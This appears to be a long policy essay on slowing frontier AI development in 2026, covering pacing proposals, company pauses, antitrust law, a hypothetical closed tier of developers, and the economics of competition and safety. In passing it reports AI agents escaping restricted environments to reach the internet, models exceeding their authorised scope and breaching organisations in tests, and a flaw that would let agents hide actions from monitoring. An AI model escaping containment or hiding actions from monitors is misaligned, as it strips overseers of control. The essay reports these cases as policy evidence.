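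His rivals answered within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct, although the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). None of the replies included a speed or a date. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

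The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that it may later make sense to turn the controls and audits into law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, observed that the Accord created no new regulatory requirements and came after three signatories had disclosed incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The companies set deadlines for oversight but none for pace, so the Accord leaves the incentive to race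 unchanged in Gan's model.

### Two proposals on one day

Two companies published proposals about pace on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. According to a critical post on the blog techtrenches.dev, the speed limit would make each frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A government agency could also block models that crossed a danger threshold without matching safeguards.

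Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the other proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. Each time a model passed a capability threshold, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

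A company can calculate perplexity during training and an inspector could repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over the risk estimates that the AI Futures Project would like to use. But companies could compare their figures only if they tested on the same unseen text. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside it, and has decided to publish its own progress on perplexity despite the commercial sensitivity. OpenAI did not propose a numerical limit, a timetable or a body to enforce one, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

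### What they stopped, and what they released

Companies stopped some work during the year. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's own pauses. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its strongest public model.

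| Company and period | What it held back | What came before | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Its Mythos model | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public | Amodei |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
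| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and tool use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Press report |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic |

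OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces it to a configuration error that a research model used to get online. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. This is a small piece of evidence that developers can use even a little extra time well.

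The Straits Times also reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had meanwhile found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

Anthropic's delay is the only pause in the table that was not prompted by an incident or a worrying model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,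 quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks is a large part of such a lead, though only a small part of the time needed in the models. If every lab took six more weeks during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 per cent, based on Gan's value for a month of delay. A delay by one company would achieve less, and a company that postpones the start of pretraining can still improve its existing AI models.

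Outsiders also cannot check the delay because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The best evidence is Anthropic's 26 October prospectus for its public share sale, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the company's model weights from theft. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

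The same doubt applies to Anthropic's 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and its successor on 9 November, 69 days later. Two weeks is about a fifth of that interval, while the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would cover most or all of it. The rule could therefore slow the company a little, if Anthropic follows it.

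The leading companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released at least five frontier models between September and early December. 9to5Mac reported the first in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026), and ASCII.jp covered Sonnet 5.5 later that month. techtrenches.dev dates the others: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to the same blog, Anthropic was also holding some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

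These dates are little evidence of how fast the companies were developing their next models, since a company prepares a release months ahead. But no company visibly waited for another. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, although OpenAI had not yet announced it. Google's launch came after the announcement and one day before OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's game, the companies could see each other's products but not how fast their rivals were developing new ones, so none of them could reward a rival for holding back.

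### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, a former Trump official and influential voice in Silicon Valley, was suspicious of the proposal on the first day. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes his warning that otherwise the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, often by making it costly for others to compete.

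The blogger at techtrenches.dev explains how this could happen here. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait before each new model. A company trying to reach the frontier would pay the same costs out of a much smaller budget. The blogger also objects to the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei published the second essay eleven days later. In October, the press had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which was weaker than Amodei's proposal. The bill would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting.

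Some of Amodei's later proposals are hard to explain as attempts at regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any rule that would let companies escape liability by complying with it. His proposed wait before using a new model for research would also slow the leaders most, because their models contribute most to further progress. Companies well behind the frontier would be exempt and could catch up. The cost of testing would protect the leaders while the wait would shrink their lead, so the law's net effect on them would depend on which was larger.

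Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge, since no law required its six-week delay or its 14-day rule. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence, because it followed a containment failure that any company would have had to fix. But a rule could make AI safer whatever the companies' motives, since a slowdown can protect both the public and the profits of the companies that ask for it. Sacks's objection is more serious for a closed tier, which would exclude competitors by law instead of just raising their costs, and whose members might help write the terms.

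In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have much force. He argues that a company could evade a required risk report if it wanted to. He also says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. METR's evaluators, for example, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mutual inspection in a closed tier would meet the same resistance, since the inspectors would work for competitors.

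### Why rivals cannot simply agree

American antitrust law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop or release products more slowly restricts output, as a cartel does when it cuts production. Companies may each decide independently to pause, but they risk breaking the law if they agree to do so.

A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the harm. AI companies that justified an agreement by citing the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument. A common technical standard that each company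 applied in its own way would probably be easier to defend.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four areas of concern: output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the sharing of competitively sensitive information. Three of them cover the remedies that the race models recommend. A common rule on speed is an output restriction. Dividing the prize so that nobody needs to finish first looks like market allocation. Companies that inspect each other's progress or pool research results are sharing sensitive information.

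Felstead lists forms of cooperation he considers useful, from joint safety testing to an agreement to pause whenever a model breaches a safety threshold. He argues that fear of antitrust prosecution, even if unfounded, could deter companies from cooperating in these ways. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead proposes legal safe harbours, modelled on existing arrangements for information sharing and joint research.

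Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reports, while Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay its own model without asking anyone, but it would take a legal risk by agreeing with its rivals on how fast all of them will go. That may be one reason the companies have exchanged public essays and endorsements instead of signing a contract.

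A closed tier would need the same permission and more, because companies that formed one privately would be jointly excluding rivals as well as limiting their own output, and joint exclusion is another classic antitrust violation. Congress could remove the problem by imposing a speed limit itself, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, or by exempting the tier's members from antitrust law. One advantage of the design is that a tier authorised by Congress could adopt a common rule that today's companies cannot negotiate without antitrust risk.

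### Small numbers, accidents or public pressure?

The small number of companies is the weakest explanation for the restraint in 2026, because the same few led the industry both in February, when Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional on having a lead, and in September, when their leaders called for pacing. Having so few companies may have made the change easier, since four executives could answer one another publicly within nine hours. Altman's offer to match Anthropic on evaluators resembles the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their experiment, but no company offered to match another's pause.

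Accidents and failed tests best explain the pauses, since they preceded four of the six in the table. Each time, the company at fault was the one that stopped, and it resumed when it was satisfied with its own repairs. Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race is partly right, because each accident interrupted one company's work while the others kept releasing models.

Public pressure probably explains the timing of the promises. Amodei's first essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, soon after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology. Members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for an enforced pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms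 set by others. Concern inside the companies mattered too, since the employees' letter came out in July. These causes are hard to separate, because the accidents made both the public and the employees more worried.

The motive for Anthropic's six-week delay is the hardest to identify. No incident preceded it, and Anthropic told investors about it before telling the public. The company's conduct is consistent with caution, fear of theft or concern for its reputation before the share sale.

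Accidents and public pressure can slow developers only if people hear about the accidents. Hugging Face, an outside company with its own reasons to report the attack, disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to OpenAI's agents. Members of a closed tier would keep more of their work secret, and they might police AI agents together without any outsider knowing what had gone wrong. Unless its founders required members to report incidents publicly, the tier would weaken the forces that did most to restrain the companies in 2026.

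## Can the tier slow down while outsiders keep developing?

Even if the members of a closed tier stopped racing one another and all followed a common rule, they could slow down only as far as their lead over outsiders allowed. If they lost that lead, they would lose the ability to enforce the ban as well as customers. If detecting banned agents requires other agents, members need better ones than any outsider could build in secret. They must therefore keep part of their lead and can use only the rest for caution.

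### Spending a lead

Suppose the tier is eight months ahead, meaning that outsiders at their present speed would need eight months to reach its current position. If the members need a three-month lead to police outsiders, they can give up five months. They could stop completely for five months, work at half speed for ten months, or work at 80 per cent of full speed for 25 months. Each option puts them five months behind where they would have been at full speed and leaves them a three-month lead. They can do this only once, and afterwards they have to match the outsiders' pace, however dangerous it is.

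If we interpolate between the delays in Gan's model, a five-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to roughly 64 per cent, which is less than half the reduction from a full year's delay.

The result changes if enforcement slows the outsiders as well. At half speed, they would take ten months to cover five months' worth of ground, so the members could stop for ten months instead of five. The members could then continue at half speed for as long as the outsiders stayed slow, whereas a longer lead would allow only one delay. If the ban instead provoked outsiders into working 25 per cent faster, they would cover the same ground in four months, and the tier would then have to keep up with the higher speed.

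The pace that members must match depends only on the fastest outsider, so a ban that stopped a hundred small laboratories but did not cover one large country would hardly change it.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

No closed tier exists, so estimates of its lead over outsiders have to rely on two existing gaps. The gap between American and Chinese models shows how far behind the strongest likely outsider is. The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shows what an outsider with enough chips can already run.

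Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison includes models as recent as December 2025.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long ago the world's best model was no better than the best open-weight model available that day. This lag averaged four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The method favours open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is the better model. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

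The lag is even longer when measured in index points. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Epoch suspects its estimate is too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

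*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI models, illustrates the problem with public tests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On a public test of repairing real software, it scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 61.

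CAISI estimates each model's overall ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with a six-month-old OpenAI model, and in cybersecurity it was level with an Anthropic model just over four months old. CAISI used nine tests in five fields to estimate that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April, lagged by about eight months.

Later estimates are similar or longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index and placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. The table subtracts the three-month margin from each estimate.

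| Comparison | Date | Lag | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, generous method (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Open-weight models, strict method (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity (CAISI) | June 2026 | 4 months | 1 month |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | Model from August 2026 | 6–7 months | 3–4 months |
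| Chinese models, average (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4, overall (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Chinese models, possible future gap (Tom's Hardware) | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Up to 6 months |

The lead looks smaller on other measures. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The gap in scores cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise, so this figure is less useful for planning a pause.

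A November test in which models tried to break into simulated company networks is closer to what a tier would have to police. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED report, gives the results from the testing company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with OpenAI's. A tier with a modest lead in skill may not be able to police opponents who can afford many more attempts.

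The lead also changes quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. If the tier paused for five months because it believed it was eight months ahead, but its real lead was four, it would end the pause one month behind.

### Would outsiders keep up their speed?

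The arithmetic assumes that outsiders continue at the same speed when the leaders slow down. Outsiders might slow down too, because following is often easier than leading. One way to follow is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, according to The Korea Times, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models in this way. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation. If their progress does depend on it, a tier that stopped releasing stronger models would leave outsiders with less to copy, and they would slow down as they approached the frontier.

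Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks it is even larger, especially because China would have to advance the frontier by itself after catching up. Both views are judgements, because the leading American companies have never all stopped together and nobody knows how fast China would go without them.

Outsiders also need chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Huawei's next AI chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's newest performs 50 quadrillion when running models. If these controls are slowing Chinese companies, governments can use trade rules to slow outsiders without having any AI agents of their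 own.

The evidence for that is thin, since it rests mainly on one company's delays. A few weeks earlier, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst had questioned whether the controls worked, arguing that Chinese researchers had become good at adapting their models to domestic hardware. Both views could be right if the controls slow Chinese companies at first but have less effect as the companies adapt. A tier that relied on a shortage of chips would then gain its extra time early, when that time is probably least useful.

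### Would a single project widen the lead?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the Western projects would make racing with China better or worse. It argues that the further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to hurry, so speeding up American development could reduce racing by creating a larger lead that would allow a pause later. A merged project could speed up by pooling the computing power of all the companies.

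China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so faster and more efficiently. Suppose pooling made the American side 25 per cent faster for a year. If China did nothing, the American lead would grow from eight months to 11. If China also became 25 per cent faster, the amount of work separating the two would stay the same, but China would need only 6.4 months to do it at its new speed. The United States would have less time to slow down than before, and would be closer to the dangerous stage.

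Forethought also gives reasons a merged project might be slower than expected. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could reduce innovation. China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

A reader commenting on the analysis went further, arguing that merging would more likely slow progress than speed it up. The speed of an AI project depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue and how to fix a failing training run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. A single project would probably be managed worse than the best of several competitors. One of the analysts tentatively agreed, but thought a large enough gain in computing power could change the answer.

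Slow progress caused by bad management would use up the tier's lead over outsiders just as deliberate pacing would. But members would gain less from the delay, because the same managers would also be running the alignment work.

Even if the lead grew, a government might not be able to use it to slow down. Forethought expects that slowing down at the crucial time, between human-level and superintelligent AI, could be politically harder if the public reason for centralising was to beat China. It thinks safety work is most valuable during that period. A tier would have a similar difficulty if its founders won support by promising to stay ahead of outsiders, because the promise would be hard to drop later, even if the lead was larger than the members needed.

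Forethought finds the overall effect on racing with China unclear. Its best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. For this reason, and because centralising concentrates power, it thinks centralising is probably harmful, though it calls the question "very unclear" and published the analysis as a rough note. It says it could be wrong if, for example, China lacks the computing power to respond. Evidence on chips since then makes that somewhat more plausible than it was in 2024.

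Unlike the single project, a closed tier would not pool its members' computing power unless they merged, so it would miss the main benefit that Forethought identifies. Closing entry could still provoke China as much as one large project would.

### The rush to qualify

A tier could also cause racing before it is founded. If its founders choose members by their capability on some future date, every developer below the required level has a reason to hurry. Some states outside the recognised nuclear group sought weapons for a related reason, because membership brought status and security they could not get otherwise. In AI, a place in the tier could be worth more than any single product, because the ban would keep rivals out for as long as it lasted.

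The less notice a developer gets before the tier closes, the faster it must work to get in. A developer three months short of the qualifying line, with a year's notice, must make 15 months of progress in 12, 25 per cent faster than its normal speed. With six months' notice it must make nine months of progress in six, 50 per cent faster. With no notice it can't catch up in time, so the founders would do best to set a cutoff date that has already passed. They would still have to negotiate the tier with several companies and probably several governments, and developers who heard about the talks would start to rush.

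Developers near the cutoff would have similar scores. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The difference is about three months of progress at the frontier's recent speed, and the margins of error overlap, so a cutoff between the two would be partly arbitrary. A company just below it would have good grounds to dispute the result and could easily change it by tuning its models to the tests.

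The rush would also make the tier's later work harder. It would come in the months before a common rule took effect, so members would begin with systems further ahead of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, such a gap can leave firms with no reason to stop.

Founders could choose members for their security and safety records instead of their capability. Companies would then have a reason to compete on security and safety, although a record is easier to exaggerate than a test score. Alternatively, founders could admit later applicants who met the same conditions. The deadline would then matter less, but each new member would add a competitor, and the tier was meant to reduce the number of competitors.

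### Theft and sabotage

Outsiders who cannot qualify could still steal the members' model weights, which is much quicker than distillation because the thief gets the finished system. The members would then have no lead over that outsider until they finished a better system, and a tier that had paused would not be developing one.

This makes it risky to save the lead for the most dangerous stage, when it would be most useful. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance of success each month, the chance of at least one theft within two years would be 38 per cent. Members who used their lead early would have less to lose, but they would be using it on weaker systems, from which they may learn less.

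Having fewer projects makes them easier to protect in some respects. Forethought points out that a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and would probably get the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. It would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready.

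Forethought argues that better security would stop criminals and weaker states from stealing models, making dangerous models less likely to spread widely, but would do less against China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive. Security could therefore help enforce a tier's ban on most outsiders without protecting its lead over the strongest one. That lead determines how long members can pause.

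A rival that cannot steal a lead in AI might try to destroy it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already shapes relations between the major powers. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Because data centres are large and hard to defend, no state could expect to reach dominance undisturbed, so each has a reason not to try.

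A closed tier would look like such a bid, particularly if its members had agents that could shut down other countries' projects. The threat of attack could help with pacing, since it would give members a reason not to get too far ahead. But they also need to stay ahead to enforce the ban, and a rival might not believe that a three-month lead was only for policing. A successful attack on the members' data centres would also reduce their capacity to police everyone else.

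The deterrence argument also depends on rivals seeing how close a project is to a decisive advantage. AI capability is harder to observe than a nuclear test because it grows gradually and companies can hide it. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Members could lower that risk by letting foreign inspectors confirm that they had slowed down, though the inspectors might learn things that helped their own country catch up.

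The simplest way to reduce these pressures would be to make China a member, which would remove the strongest outsider and the most capable saboteur. It might also widen the tier's lead over the remaining outsiders. According to Tom's Hardware, the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so if their developers joined and stopped publishing the weights of models that could run as agents, other outsiders would lose the best models to build on. The rivalry between the two countries would continue inside the tier, but a common rule could at least bind both.

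## Does a developer without rivals have less reason to be careful?

If the ban holds and no outsider comes close to catching up, a tier with one member would have time to slow down without being overtaken. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a team takes complete precautions, but only because the model includes no other reason to hurry. A real developer has investors to satisfy or a budget to justify, and ambitions of its own. How it used the time would depend on what it could gain by moving faster and what it could lose if something went wrong.

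### What the next product is worth

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry does, because part of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

For example, if a company earns 100 a month from the only AI agent on sale and would earn 150 from a better one, launching the better agent adds 50 a month. A newcomer with no sales that could take the whole market would gain 150. Each month of delay therefore costs the newcomer three times as much. If another month of testing would save either company 100 in expected losses from accidents, the monopolist would test and the newcomer would launch.

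The effect is weaker when a new product creates its own market. An agent that can run a laboratory may take few sales from one that books travel. If the monopolist could sell both and earn 250, a month's delay would cost it 150, the same as it costs the newcomer. AI developers hope to build products of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh's model illustrates the result, since its monopolist accepts more danger when better technology is worth more.

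The effect can also reverse when entry is possible. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist may have more to gain from an invention than a newcomer, because it would lose its monopoly if the newcomer got the invention first. Suppose an outsider's launch would cut the company's income from 100 to 30 a month. Being first would then be worth 120 a month instead of 50, so the company would skip the month of testing. A sole member of the tier would therefore be patient only while it believed the ban was working. Even a false rumour of a secret project abroad could end that patience.

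### What there is to lose

The other argument for monopoly comes from banking. When competition is weak, a bank's licence brings in steady profits that the owners lose if the bank fails, so they have a reason to avoid gambles. Economists call the value of the licence its franchise value, or charter value.

Suppose a gamble brings a gain of 5 and carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin. A firm worth more than about 500 would decline, because its expected loss from ruin exceeds the gain. If the market for AI agents were worth 1,000 in total, a sole developer would expect to lose 10 and refuse the gamble, while four equal members of a closed tier, worth 250 each, would each expect to lose only 2.5 and accept it.

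Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) tested whether market power made large American bank holding companies more cautious. Deposit insurance had long allowed banks to gamble with government-guaranteed money, yet few failed until the 1980s. Keeley attributed the change to rising competition, which had eroded the value of bank charters. He found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid investors less for the risk of default on large uninsured deposits. But good management might explain both the market power and the caution.

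John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this argument leaves out the bank's borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more take bigger risks. Suppose a borrower can choose a safe project with a 95 per cent chance of returning 130 or a risky one with a 70 per cent chance of returning 137, and repays nothing if the project fails. If the borrower owes 105, the safe project is worth 23.75 on average after repayment and the risky one 22.4. If a monopoly bank raises the debt to 115, the safe project is worth 14.25 and the risky one 15.4, so the borrower switches to the risky project. The lack of competition has made the bank's loans riskier, however careful the bank is.

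Later work found that both effects can be present. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that higher interest rates also give a bank more income from the loans that borrowers repay, which helps cover its losses on the ones they don't. In their model, the risk of bank failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

Outsiders would be in something like the borrowers' position. If the tier's members charged a great deal for the use of agents, or refused to let outsiders use them, outsiders would have more to gain from stealing a model or building an agent in secret. A sole developer could therefore be careful in its own laboratory and still make the world outside more dangerous. This is a reason for the founders to control the price and terms of access.

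Franchise value has another weakness as a protection for the public, which is that the firm counts only its own losses. Suppose the accident that ruins the firm worth 1,000 also costs everyone else 100,000. If the chance of an accident is 0.4 per cent, the firm expects to lose 4 and accepts the gamble for its gain of 5, while other people expect to lose 400. A monopoly raises the firm's stake from 100 to 1,000, which is an improvement, but that is still a small part of the harm. The gap between the firm's stake and the harm closes only for an accident so large that the owners could not escape it.

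A valuable franchise makes a firm careful only if the firm also expects to lose it after an accident. If the chance of losing it were one in four, the firm worth 1,000 would expect to lose 2.5 instead of 10 from the original gamble, and it would accept. Governments have rescued large banks because they thought letting the banks fail would do too much harm. A sole developer that also enforced the ban on everyone else would be even harder to close, because closing it would leave nobody to stop banned agents.

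### What a rival provides

Competition also gives developers some reasons to be careful that a monopoly removes. A business whose AI agent deletes its files can switch to another supplier, so developers have reason to spend money on reliability to avoid losing customers. With only one developer, customers could only keep its agent or do without one.

Staff can also leave for a rival or start one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements that included how to handle safety. Under a closed tier, they would have needed the government's permission to build agents anywhere else. If there were only one developer, a researcher who objected to its decisions could still resign and speak publicly, but could not do the same work for a more careful employer, so the developer would lose less by ignoring the objection.

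Rivals also let a regulator compare developers. If four companies test for a dangerous ability and one reports far fewer problems than the others, an inspector has reason to examine that company more closely. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer applied this idea to regulated monopolies, proposing that the price each could charge be based on the costs of similar firms elsewhere. A government with only one developer would have no such comparison, and would have to judge the developer's risk mostly from what the developer reported.

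Competing teams also find each other's errors. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misaligned behaviour and published the results. Independent evaluators can do some of this work, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. But they depend on the access the company allows them, and they rarely have the chips to build a comparable system. A rival developer has the chips and a commercial reason to publish its findings. Rivals may share blind spots, though, in which case the second team adds little.

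### Racing to the top

Amodei goes further and claims that competition can raise safety. He calls this a "race to the top," in which one company adopts a good practice, customers and prospective employees notice, and rivals copy it to keep up. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His company, Anthropic, funded this research for years before it had any commercial use, and other companies then built similar teams. Anthropic benefits from the claim, because developers that worry about AI usually use it to justify helping to build AI.

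The best evidence that a developer without rivals has less reason to be careful is the spread of safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle more dangerous models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A sole developer would have had no other company to copy or impress.

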